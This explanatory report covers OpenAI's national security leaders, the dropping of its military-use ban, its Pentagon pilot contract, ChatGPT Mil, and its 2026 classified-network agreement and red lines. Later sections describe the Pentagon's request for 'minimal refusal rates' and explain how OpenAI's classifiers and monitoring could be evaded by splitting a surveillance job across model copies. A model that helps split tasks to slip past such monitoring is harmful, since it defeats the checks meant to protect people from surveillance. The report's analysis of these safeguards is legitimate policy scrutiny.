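# OpenAI's national security leaders and OpenAI for Government

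## The people in charge and the end of the ban on military use

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned military use of its AI models until January 2024. It has since become a supplier to the US Defense Department, and in February 2026 it agreed to run its models on the department's classified networks. Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, both former Pentagon officials, have led much of that work. Mulligan builds partnerships with defense and intelligence agencies, and Baker heads national security policy.

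Their jobs matter because OpenAI itself sets many of the limits on military use, through its contracts and its usage policies (the published rules on what customers may do with its products). Mulligan and Baker bring OpenAI inside knowledge of its military customer.

The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, so documents may use either name. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to spread AI through the armed forces, awarded OpenAI a pilot contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025.

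### Mulligan and Baker

Mulligan was the first person Barack Obama hired for his US Senate campaign, and she then studied law at UCLA. She later worked in the Justice Department, the intelligence community and on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. She also ran national security work at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, according to *Katrina Mulligan*, a biography from the California retreat center Sunnylands. At the Pentagon she was principal deputy assistant secretary for special operations and low-intensity conflict. Her last government job, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*, was chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth.

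She joined OpenAI around the start of 2024. On July 17, 2025, she said at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual foreign policy conference, that she had started "about a year and a half ago" (transcript, *Cracking the Code*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) also gives 2024. An account by ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, places her arrival when ChatGPT was barely six months old, which implies mid-2023, but her own count is better evidence. By her count, she arrived close to the month when OpenAI dropped its ban. She said at Aspen that she was perhaps the second person at the company with any national security background.

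Baker entered government as a Presidential Management Fellow at the White House budget office. She later served as deputy chief of staff to Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, as national security adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren, and as senior director for strategic planning at the National Security Council. The Senate confirmed her as deputy under secretary of defense for policy in February 2022, and she then became acting under secretary, the Pentagon's top policy official. This history comes from the speaker notes for OpenAI's event *Daybreak* (2026).

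Baker's start date is less clear. In June 2025, Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* mentioned that OpenAI had recently brought in a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy team. The article didn't name the official, but the description fits Baker better than Mulligan, who had been at OpenAI for well over a year by then. Baker certainly held the job by April 2026, when Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reported on a talk she gave.

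Sources give Mulligan different titles. In June 2025, The Washington Times called her head of federal partnerships, FedScoop's *Inside OpenAI's growing business with the federal government* called her head of national security policy and partnerships, and Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* called her the national security head at OpenAI for Government. ClearanceJobs lists her as director of national security partnerships. The most likely explanation is that her original post covered both policy and partnerships and was split when Baker arrived.

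OpenAI listed Baker as Head of National Security Policy in September 2026. She is the unnamed executive in the headline of Capelouto (2026), *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*, published by the news site Semafor that same month. Mulligan's latest dated title is from March 2026, when UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026) described her as OpenAI's "first head of national security policy and partnerships". It is not certain that she still held the partnerships post at the end of the year.

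### Who sells and who makes policy

OpenAI for Government is the unit that sells the company's products to public bodies and deploys them. When OpenAI launched the unit in June 2025, it moved its existing work with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the Treasury there. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of Government Cyber Integration*, the unit offers agencies versions of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, and direct access to the models for their own software. Mulligan led the unit's national security work in 2025.

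Global Affairs, led by Chris Lehane, handles policy and relations with governments and includes the National Security Policy team. Another advertisement, OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, describes some of the team's work. The person hired would manage relations with the federal agencies that test advanced models for hacking ability, while OpenAI's engineers would usually design and run the tests. The job reports to the Head of National Security Policy. OpenAI's *National Security Lead, State and Local Government, Global Affairs* describes a similar post, dealing with police forces and state homeland security advisers, that reports to a "Head of Global National Security Policy". That title is probably a slightly different name for Baker's job.

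The division between the two departments is less clear in practice. Mulligan told UCLA School of Law that on a given day she might be designing guardrails for the technology's use, structuring agreements with the Defense Department, or negotiating terms. So a person responsible for winning partnerships also helps to write the limits on them. A practical argument for this is that someone who has worked in special operations policy can foresee how a clause will work in the field. But it also means that people with a stake in the deal help to set its limits.

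Caroline Zier is OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives. She was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense and has more than 15 years of experience in defense policy. The headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a larger role than her title does. Her public appearances have been about policy. At a Hudson Institute conference on November 2, 2026, she advised US officials to consider what they would get in return for any information they shared in AI talks with China. In September, Baker had sounded slightly more open to such talks, treating communication between the two countries as a starting point.

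On the day Zier spoke, OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army Secretary, as senior counselor for national security modernization. In this new advisory post, Driscoll will work with senior leadership and outside partners, mainly on US allies' use of AI, and will explain to OpenAI's teams what security institutions need. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the appointment builds on Daybreak, the company's cyber defense program. Unlike Mulligan and Baker, who made their careers largely under Democratic presidents, Driscoll served in the Trump administration. He left in September 2026 after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

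Driscoll joined OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier, only two months after resigning as Army secretary. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University's business school, said the move could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. Lee saw it as part of a pattern of hiring senior officials to strengthen the company's business with government. An earlier case was Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, who joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Driscoll did not answer Fortune's request for comment, but said in the company's announcement that he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly.

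Federal law allows such moves but restricts what former officials may do. Section 207 of the federal criminal code permanently bars them from representing a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. It also bars senior officials for one year from contacting their old department on someone else's behalf to seek official action. The defense authorization act for 2018 adds a one- or two-year ban on lobbying the Pentagon, depending on rank. Under these rules, Driscoll could not lobby the Army for OpenAI until at least September 2027. A one-year bar on Mulligan would have expired in early 2025, months before the CDAO contract. Section 207 does not stop former officials from advising colleagues in private, and Driscoll's job description includes explaining the military's needs to OpenAI's teams.

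### From a ban on "military and warfare" to drone defense

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten page omitted "military and warfare". It prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI did not announce the change, which became public through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

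The old wording excluded a whole field of activity, while the new wording restricted uses based only on the harm they might cause. An Army clerk who uses ChatGPT to draft a purchase order for boots would seem to break the old rule, because the customer is a military, but not the new one. A soldier who asks for help building a bomb would break both.

OpenAI gave two explanations. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. In a later email, Felix said that OpenAI also wanted to pursue national security uses that fit its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to a fuller version of this explanation in Army Technology, OpenAI was already working with DARPA to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and it was unclear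 whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this. The second explanation is more convincing, because OpenAI could have made the policy clearer without deleting its clearest prohibition, whereas a contract with a Pentagon agency was plainly hard to reconcile with that prohibition.

In January 2024 OpenAI told The Washington Times that customers still could not use its tools to harm people, develop weapons, conduct communications surveillance or destroy property. The newspaper wrongly reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had erased its ban on weapons development; the company had reworded the ban but kept it. Felix declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

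Specialists who compared the two texts for The Intercept criticized the new one. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who works on the safety of autonomous systems, thought it put compliance with the law ahead of safety, since much of warfare is lawful. She expected language models' errors and biases to make military operations less precise and cause civilian deaths. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. OpenAI had also refused to say whether it would enforce the old ban, The Intercept reported in 2023.

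Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, predicted that a rule about "weapons" alone would leave OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons in the narrow sense. She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon works only as part of a larger system of command and control.

Even before January 2024, the ban left the Pentagon a way to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, an existing supplier. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, resold its software and was a major defense contractor, as Suchman and Myers West both pointed out. Custom chatbots on OpenAI's own site also suggested to The Intercept that some military staff were already using ChatGPT directly for paperwork.

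On October 24, 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) published a statement of its own approach. It repeated the company's ban on using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. It also said that the Product Policy and National Security teams formally reviewed each proposed use against the usage policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. These terms are broad, and the statement included no tests that an outsider could use to apply them. OpenAI gave mild examples, citing its existing work with DARPA on network defense and with the US Agency for International Development on administrative tasks, as well as possible work on logistics, translation, research and reducing civilian harm.

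Six weeks later, on December 4, 2024, OpenAI and Anduril, a company that makes weapons and military software, announced that they would work together on defense against drones. The partnership brought OpenAI much closer to combat. The press release, reprinted as ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), describes combining OpenAI's models with Anduril's defense systems and Lattice software platform to help US and allied forces "detect, assess and respond to" airborne threats in real time. OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push into defense yet.

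Whether this fits the rules of October 2024 depends on what "respond" covers. If a model sorts sensor data and tells an operator that an object is probably a hostile drone, OpenAI can say that it has neither developed a weapon nor used one. If the system then shoots the drone down, it has destroyed property, and the model's output was one of the steps. The defensive purpose matters, because the system is meant to protect people from attack and many of the targets have no crew. But this is very close to the arrangement Suchman described eleven months earlier, in which the model is part of the surrounding system and someone else's product does the shooting.

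### The case for military adoption

Mulligan told UCLA School of Law that the government took a direct part in earlier advances such as nuclear power, the internet and GPS, while private companies are developing advanced AI without it. She concluded that the most important national security decisions of the decade would be made at AI companies, and that this was a reason to join one. Her history is a little loose, since her list also includes electricity, which private inventors and firms brought to market, but her conclusion does not depend on that example. At Aspen she said that the government should be able to look inside the leading laboratories before they release a model, and that this happened only case by case.

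Mulligan also worries that democracies could build the best AI and still fall behind because low trust keeps their institutions from using it. She cited a survey by the public relations firm Edelman that put trust in AI at around 30 percent in the United States and above 70 percent in China. Her remedy is practice. "You do not get fit by reading about working out," she told students at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, as reported in Cherwell's *Katrina Mulligan on AI, security, and the race to the future*. She expects the best military uses to come from service members who have access to the tools. At a conference held by the Cipher Brief, a national security publication, she urged each agency to pick the three to five processes that define its mission and rebuild them around AI.

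Most of her examples are office work. In Army contracting, she estimates that AI could save 500 hours of labor on each of 250,000 contracts a year, or 125 million hours, according to AI Accelerator Institute's *Transforming the enterprise*. That is about a year's work for 60,000 people, and it is best read as a ceiling because it assumes the full saving on every contract. At Aspen she also named military health care, research into brain injury and the Pentagon's audit, which it has repeatedly failed. She said there that the greatest risk from AI was that institutions would keep working as they always had.

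She was more careful about combat. When the moderator, Kaitlan Collins of CNN, asked about the battlefield, Mulligan advised against starting with it because the models needed more testing before anyone relied on them in war. She said that mass surveillance and removing humans from critical decisions were things "we aren't in the business of doing right now". At Oxford she named both among her main worries, along with weapon development. At Aspen she also said that she did not know what the future held, and that OpenAI would need to stress-test its policy lines as the models improved.

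Emma Belcher, president of Plowshares, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, pressed her on this from the audience. Belcher said recent studies had found that war games relying on AI escalated to nuclear use disproportionately often, and suggested that bias in the data might be the cause. Mulligan replied that she did not know the studies, and that a war game OpenAI had just hosted at Aspen had not ended that way. She then turned to the company's work with the national laboratories, where OpenAI's models run on a classified supercomputer. She argued that AI could help scientists certify each year that the nuclear stockpile still works, and so help the United States keep its commitment not to test nuclear weapons.

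Belcher's point was about how often AI leads players toward escalation, and a single game with a different ending is very little evidence of that. The stockpile work may well be valuable, but it does not address her point, because the laboratories use the models for physics calculations, which is different from advising a commander in a crisis.

Another member of the audience asked who decides which values go into the models. Mulligan said that the companies do, and that there is no real regulation or oversight of how they do it. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and she invited the public to argue with it. She also praised the CDAO for signing contracts with several AI companies before it had fixed its requirements, and said of the government, "We have a better insight into what it should be doing than they do." That may be true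 of the technology, but it also means that a supplier is helping to decide what its customer needs, which is the kind of influence that worries people about companies hiring former officials.

Baker shares the general view but includes a wider range of uses. In April 2026 she said that AI could affect all kinds of national security work, from paperwork to "potentially revolutionizing the targeting cycle", the process by which a military finds, selects and strikes targets. She was speaking about the technology's potential and did not say that OpenAI offered such a service. Even so, Mulligan had advised against beginning with combat nine months earlier, and OpenAI had since signed its agreement for classified networks. Baker also said, according to Nextgov, that no language model, including OpenAI's, is foolproof, and that mistakes in defense can have far more serious consequences than elsewhere.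 Part of her answer is to bring OpenAI's engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to explain what the models can do. She admitted some worry that the country would "try a bunch of wrong things" before it found the right one.

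## The June 2025 launch and the $200 million Pentagon contract

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on June 16, 2025, the day the Pentagon announced the pilot contract. The new unit took over OpenAI's existing federal projects, including ChatGPT Gov, a version of the chatbot that agencies can run in their own secure cloud accounts, and its work with the National Institutes of Health. When ChatGPT Gov came out in January 2025, Fox News reported that OpenAI counted more than 90,000 ChatGPT users at 3,500 federal, state and local agencies. They had sent over 19 million messages since the start of 2024, or about 210 per user, which suggests that many were trying ChatGPT out and did not yet depend on it.

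The unit offered public bodies OpenAI's most capable models, hands-on support and early information about coming products. It also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis", which OpenAI did not describe further. A custom model can differ from the commercial one in its knowledge and in which requests it will carry out.

### The terms of the contract

According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the CDAO gave OpenAI Public Sector LLC a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" worth $200 million. The office committed $1,999,998 of that at signing, from its 2025 research budget. OpenAI would do most of the work in and around Washington and finish by about July 2026.

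The $200 million is the most the Pentagon may spend under the agreement, and it committed only $2 million on the first day. Even the full amount was only about 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue, which was running at $10 billion according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that other big Pentagon technology contracts also have huge headline values but spread them over several years, sometimes a decade. OpenAI had about one year, so the Pentagon would have had to expand the work very quickly to spend the full amount.

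An other transaction agreement is a contract outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. The Pentagon uses these agreements to buy prototypes quickly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), relaying one expert's view, called them "the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals". Outsiders also have trouble following the money because the agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending record.

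If a company wins a prototype agreement in competition and completes it successfully, the Pentagon may award it a follow-on production contract without a new competition. In one of the awards listed for June 16, the Navy used this exception to give Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million for wireless networks for civilian mariners. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database entry on OpenAI's agreement, lists it as competed, so OpenAI may be able to use the same route.

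OpenAI and the Pentagon described the work differently. The Pentagon wanted prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains", with "enterprise" meaning the running of the organization. In its announcement, OpenAI described administrative operations and gave three examples: health care for service members and their families, data on programs and acquisitions, and cyber defense. It added that all uses had to comply with its usage policies, which still prohibited developing or using weapons. The work may well have begun with these examples, and Mulligan gave similar ones at Aspen a month later, but OpenAI did not mention in its announcement that the contract also covered warfighting.

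In July 2025 the CDAO made similar awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon was trying out four suppliers at once, for up to $800 million in all.

### What the released records add

The Intercept published many more details in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* on September 8, 2026. The news site had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the four deals. The prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The contracts also describe refining the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Of those three fields, OpenAI's launch announcement had mentioned only cybersecurity.

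The agreements cover much more than the sale of software. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief officials on how their models perform, comment on the department's AI strategy and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises. This access may be worth more to OpenAI than the $2 million, because learning about the Pentagon's problems early puts it in a good position to sell solutions.

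The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized the 2024 policy change and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and favored speculative dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessments. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers, because they know things about their unreleased models that nobody else can know, but it has much less reason to accept their answers without checking them.

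Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, went further, describing engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published passages support her claim of close cooperation but do not establish that OpenAI built a targeting tool. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables that might settle the question, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

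By March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had extended the end date of OpenAI's pilot from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027, according to the HigherGov database. The total committed was still about $2 million, and the potential value listed in the database had risen by one dollar. An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. It also reflects the agreement for classified networks, so that agreement seems to have grown out of the pilot rather than replaced it. The database may be missing later payments, but the public record accounts for only about 1% of the $200 million.

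OpenAI got more committed money from a much less well-known contract. In October 2025 it signed a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" with US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists the contract's value as $3.5 million, all of it committed. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to lead Cyber Command. Jack Poulson, who reported on the deal in a newsletter, asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to avoid a conflict of interest involving Nakasone, but the company did not reply.

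It is unclear what OpenAI delivered under the pilot. The Intercept reports that the four companies' prototypes became the basis for the tools now on classified networks. The Pentagon calls ChatGPT Mil, its chatbot for unclassified work, the "adoption phase" of the 2025 partnership. When OpenAI mentioned the pilot in February 2026, it gave no results for health care or acquisition data.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

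The records also include a version of the contract, numbered P00003, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says it turned down the request.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain requests, meaning that they decline to do what the user asks. The refusal rate is the share of requests that they decline. A developer can lower this rate by correcting mistaken refusals or by letting the model do things that it used to decline for good reason, and it is impossible to tell from the rate alone which of these happened.

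Military users can object that a model built for the public may refuse questions they have a legitimate need to ask. An Army doctor may ask how a nerve agent attacks the body, and a bomb disposal technician may ask how insurgents wire a detonator. A cautious model may refuse both because the same questions could be alarming from an anonymous member of the public. The Pentagon also had a broader objection to suppliers' rules. In its AI strategy memo of January 2026, as quoted by the website longform.social, it called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On that view, the law and the chain of command, rather than the supplier, should decide what a model does for a soldier.

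Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That reading is possible, but the redacted text does not prove it, because the Pentagon might have wanted to count only refusals of legitimate requests. Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026) objects more persuasively that each refusal OpenAI removes transfers a decision from its policy staff to the military operator. Suppose an officer asks a model to compile profiles of American protesters from commercial data. A refusal would at least force the officer to find another way or ask a superior, but if the model complies, the only remaining checks are the law, the contract and whoever is monitoring the system.

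OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document seemed to be an early Pentagon draft and that the department had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

Some of the evidence suggests otherwise. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate form shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded P00003 on February 6, 2026. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

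OpenAI's account could still be true, because the form proves only that the parties signed some version of P00003, and an earlier draft could have had the same number. Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's. It covers only active contracts, while Evans said that OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language. The Pentagon could settle this by releasing the signed text. On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses.

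However, the signed contract would not show how the model behaves. Direct Message News points out that OpenAI can adjust refusal rates without a clause requiring it. Sending the same requests to the military and commercial versions would provide better evidence.

### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

The most visible product of the partnership is a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The portal opened on December 9, 2025 with a single model, Google's Gemini, and had more than one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. OpenAI announced that it would add ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, three days after the date on the P00003 form. The disputed version of the contract may well have covered this work.

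OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) listed tasks such as summarizing policy documents, drafting contracts and preparing compliance checklists. The company promised to keep the data inside the government's systems and not to train its public models on it. It also described the safeguards as "supporting all lawful uses". Eight months earlier, OpenAI had said that all uses in the pilot must comply with its own policies, which can be stricter than the law. The new phrase is close to what the Pentagon wanted. But it comes from a sentence about technical reliability, so OpenAI may not have intended a change of policy.

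In June an OpenAI official expected the product to arrive in "early July", but it went live on August 31 as ChatGPT Mil. Preparation took so long partly because of security testing, which a former defense official described in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment for a model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. ChatGPT Mil is cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

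Grok, xAI's model, joined the portal on the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but dropped it after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Officials on both sides told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI's practical reason was that ChatGPT needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. An OpenAI official suggested using the models to plan disaster relief with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, reconcile supply and maintenance records, and draft transport requirements. Navy rules also prohibit entering personally identifiable or protected health information on the portal, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). A Navy clinic therefore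 could not enter a patient's records into ChatGPT Mil, although health care was the first example in OpenAI's description of the pilot.

The Pentagon's best evidence that the portal saves time comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The department told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers there had used the portal to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Such an order usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The result comes from a single exercise, and the department that reported it also runs the portal. It also predates ChatGPT Mil by three months, so OpenAI's tool did not contribute to it.

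The number of users has grown quickly. The Department of War counted more than 1.6 million in the portal's first six months, and Military Times reported 1.7 million at the end of August. In late September the Pentagon's top AI official said that more than two million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Many early users probably used it only occasionally. The first 1.6 million sent "tens of millions" of prompts, and even 90 million would be only about two per person per week. These figures cover the whole portal, so they do not show how many people chose ChatGPT.

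### Discounts for the rest of government

OpenAI won government users outside the Pentagon by charging almost nothing at first. In August 2025 it agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, to supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. The offer covered the entire executive branch, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025).

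Under a second agreement, announced on September 10, 2026, OpenAI charges agencies by usage, with no minimum spend. The agreement runs for 27 months from October 1, 2026. OpenAI waives its usual license fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage, which it measures in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It also offers these terms to state, local and tribal governments, and gives verified public bodies half-price access to Daybreak Blue, a service for cyber defenders (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026).

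For an agency with 10,000 users, the waived license fee would be worth $1.8 million a year. But if those users each ran up $20 of usage a month at standard prices, the agency would still owe $1.2 million a year after the discount, compared with $1 under the 2025 offer. GSA's Laura Stanton said that the earlier deals let agencies try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase, and that charging by use was the logical next step. Offering a tool for almost nothing and then charging for it is also a familiar way to build a market, because staff who have spent a year organizing their work around the tool may find it hard to give up. Agencies are still free to stop paying, since there is no minimum.

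OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT and that the new terms made about 23 million eligible. Access is a weaker measure than use, and OpenAI chose its own success stories. In one, Georgia's Department of Revenue now digitizes a tax form in 15 minutes, a job that used to take up to two weeks.

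## The 2026 agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached its classified agreement the same week the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The next day Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and within a day the two sides had a rough framework, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand on February 26. On the afternoon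 of February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can keep military contractors from using its products. A few hours later Altman announced OpenAI's deal.

A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, however, an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) expects the request to succeed (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

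OpenAI announced the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on, so it was puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, offered an explanation in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He wrote that the contract refers to existing legal authorities and includes agreed safety mechanisms, and that Anthropic had turned down the same compromise. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach this deal. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and that it opposed the supply chain label.

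### The red lines and the means of enforcing them

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on February 28, 2026, sets out three red lines. The Pentagon may not use the company's models to conduct mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically, as in a "social credit" system. To enforce these limits, OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment, its safety stack, staff with security clearances, and the terms of the contract.

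Cloud-only deployment means the models run in data centers and never on edge devices such as drones. A drone that has lost its connection therefore cannot use an OpenAI model to pick its next target. But the restriction does not control how people use the models' answers, which they can copy into any other military system. The Pentagon also gives up little by accepting the restriction for now. According to Understanding AI, the most advanced models need too much computing power to fit in a drone and are poor at real-time targeting.

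The safety stack is OpenAI's name for the trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring it runs around a model. A classifier is a program that scans requests or answers for signs of prohibited use. These tools should work best on explicit requests, such as an officer asking for a list of American journalists ranked by loyalty. They work less well when users divide a job into small parts. One copy of the model could clean up a file of phone locations, a second could match phones to home addresses, and a third could summarize where each person goes. Understanding AI warns that each copy might have too little context to recognize mass surveillance. The software also cannot tell from the text alone whether a phone belongs to an American or whether an officer really examined a proposed target.

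OpenAI says that its setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, but it has not explained how this works on a classified network. The "System Oversight" section of the February 27 contract amendment might explain it, but the government redacted the whole section before giving the document to The Intercept. The documents released on Google and xAI have no such section, but the government has not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so it is unclear whether OpenAI negotiated better oversight.

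Cleared staff can learn things that software can't detect, such as what a unit is trying to achieve. OpenAI promised to send engineers to work with the government and to keep safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". But the released amendment describes the engineers' job as helping government employees set up and use the system, not as inspecting what those employees do. The engineers would also be few compared with the department's more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. An engineer who discovered a secret surveillance program might risk their career, and even prosecution, by reporting it outside official channels.

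The last safeguard is the contract, which OpenAI can end if the Pentagon breaks the terms. OpenAI would first have to find out about the violation, then confront a customer that had just blacklisted another supplier over its conditions. The threat to leave weakened in May, when the Pentagon cleared eight companies, including OpenAI, for its classified networks. Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

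### What the published clauses allow

OpenAI published a few clauses of the contract. They allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", except for certain prohibited uses. Most of these prohibitions are narrower than the red lines.

| Red line | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Original text: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with existing legal authorities. Added March 2: no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
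| No directing of autonomous weapons systems | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No use to "assume other high-stakes decisions" where the same authorities require a person's approval |

The condition in the weapons clause matters because US law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, as Understanding AI notes. If Pentagon policy allows a weapon to attack without human control, the red line still prohibits an OpenAI model from directing it, but the clause does not. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which implies that the Pentagon may use AI in such systems. Altman's announcement was also looser than the red line, referring to "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's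 *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). A commander can be responsible for a weapon's actions without approving each one, a distinction that became important again in the July 2026 principles.

The clause on policing has the same structure. It prohibits domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" the Posse Comitatus Act and other law. That act restricts the use of troops as police. If a president lawfully sent soldiers to an American city under an exception to the act, the clause would not stop them from using the model there.

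Suppose a military command runs an OpenAI model in a secure data center and gives it drone footage and intelligence reports. The model ranks buildings to strike, an officer approves each one, and a pilot drops the bombs. The published text does not prohibit this, because the model stays in the cloud, the aircraft is not autonomous, and a person makes the decision. Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented it either. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's technology for "target identification" in its bombing of Iran.

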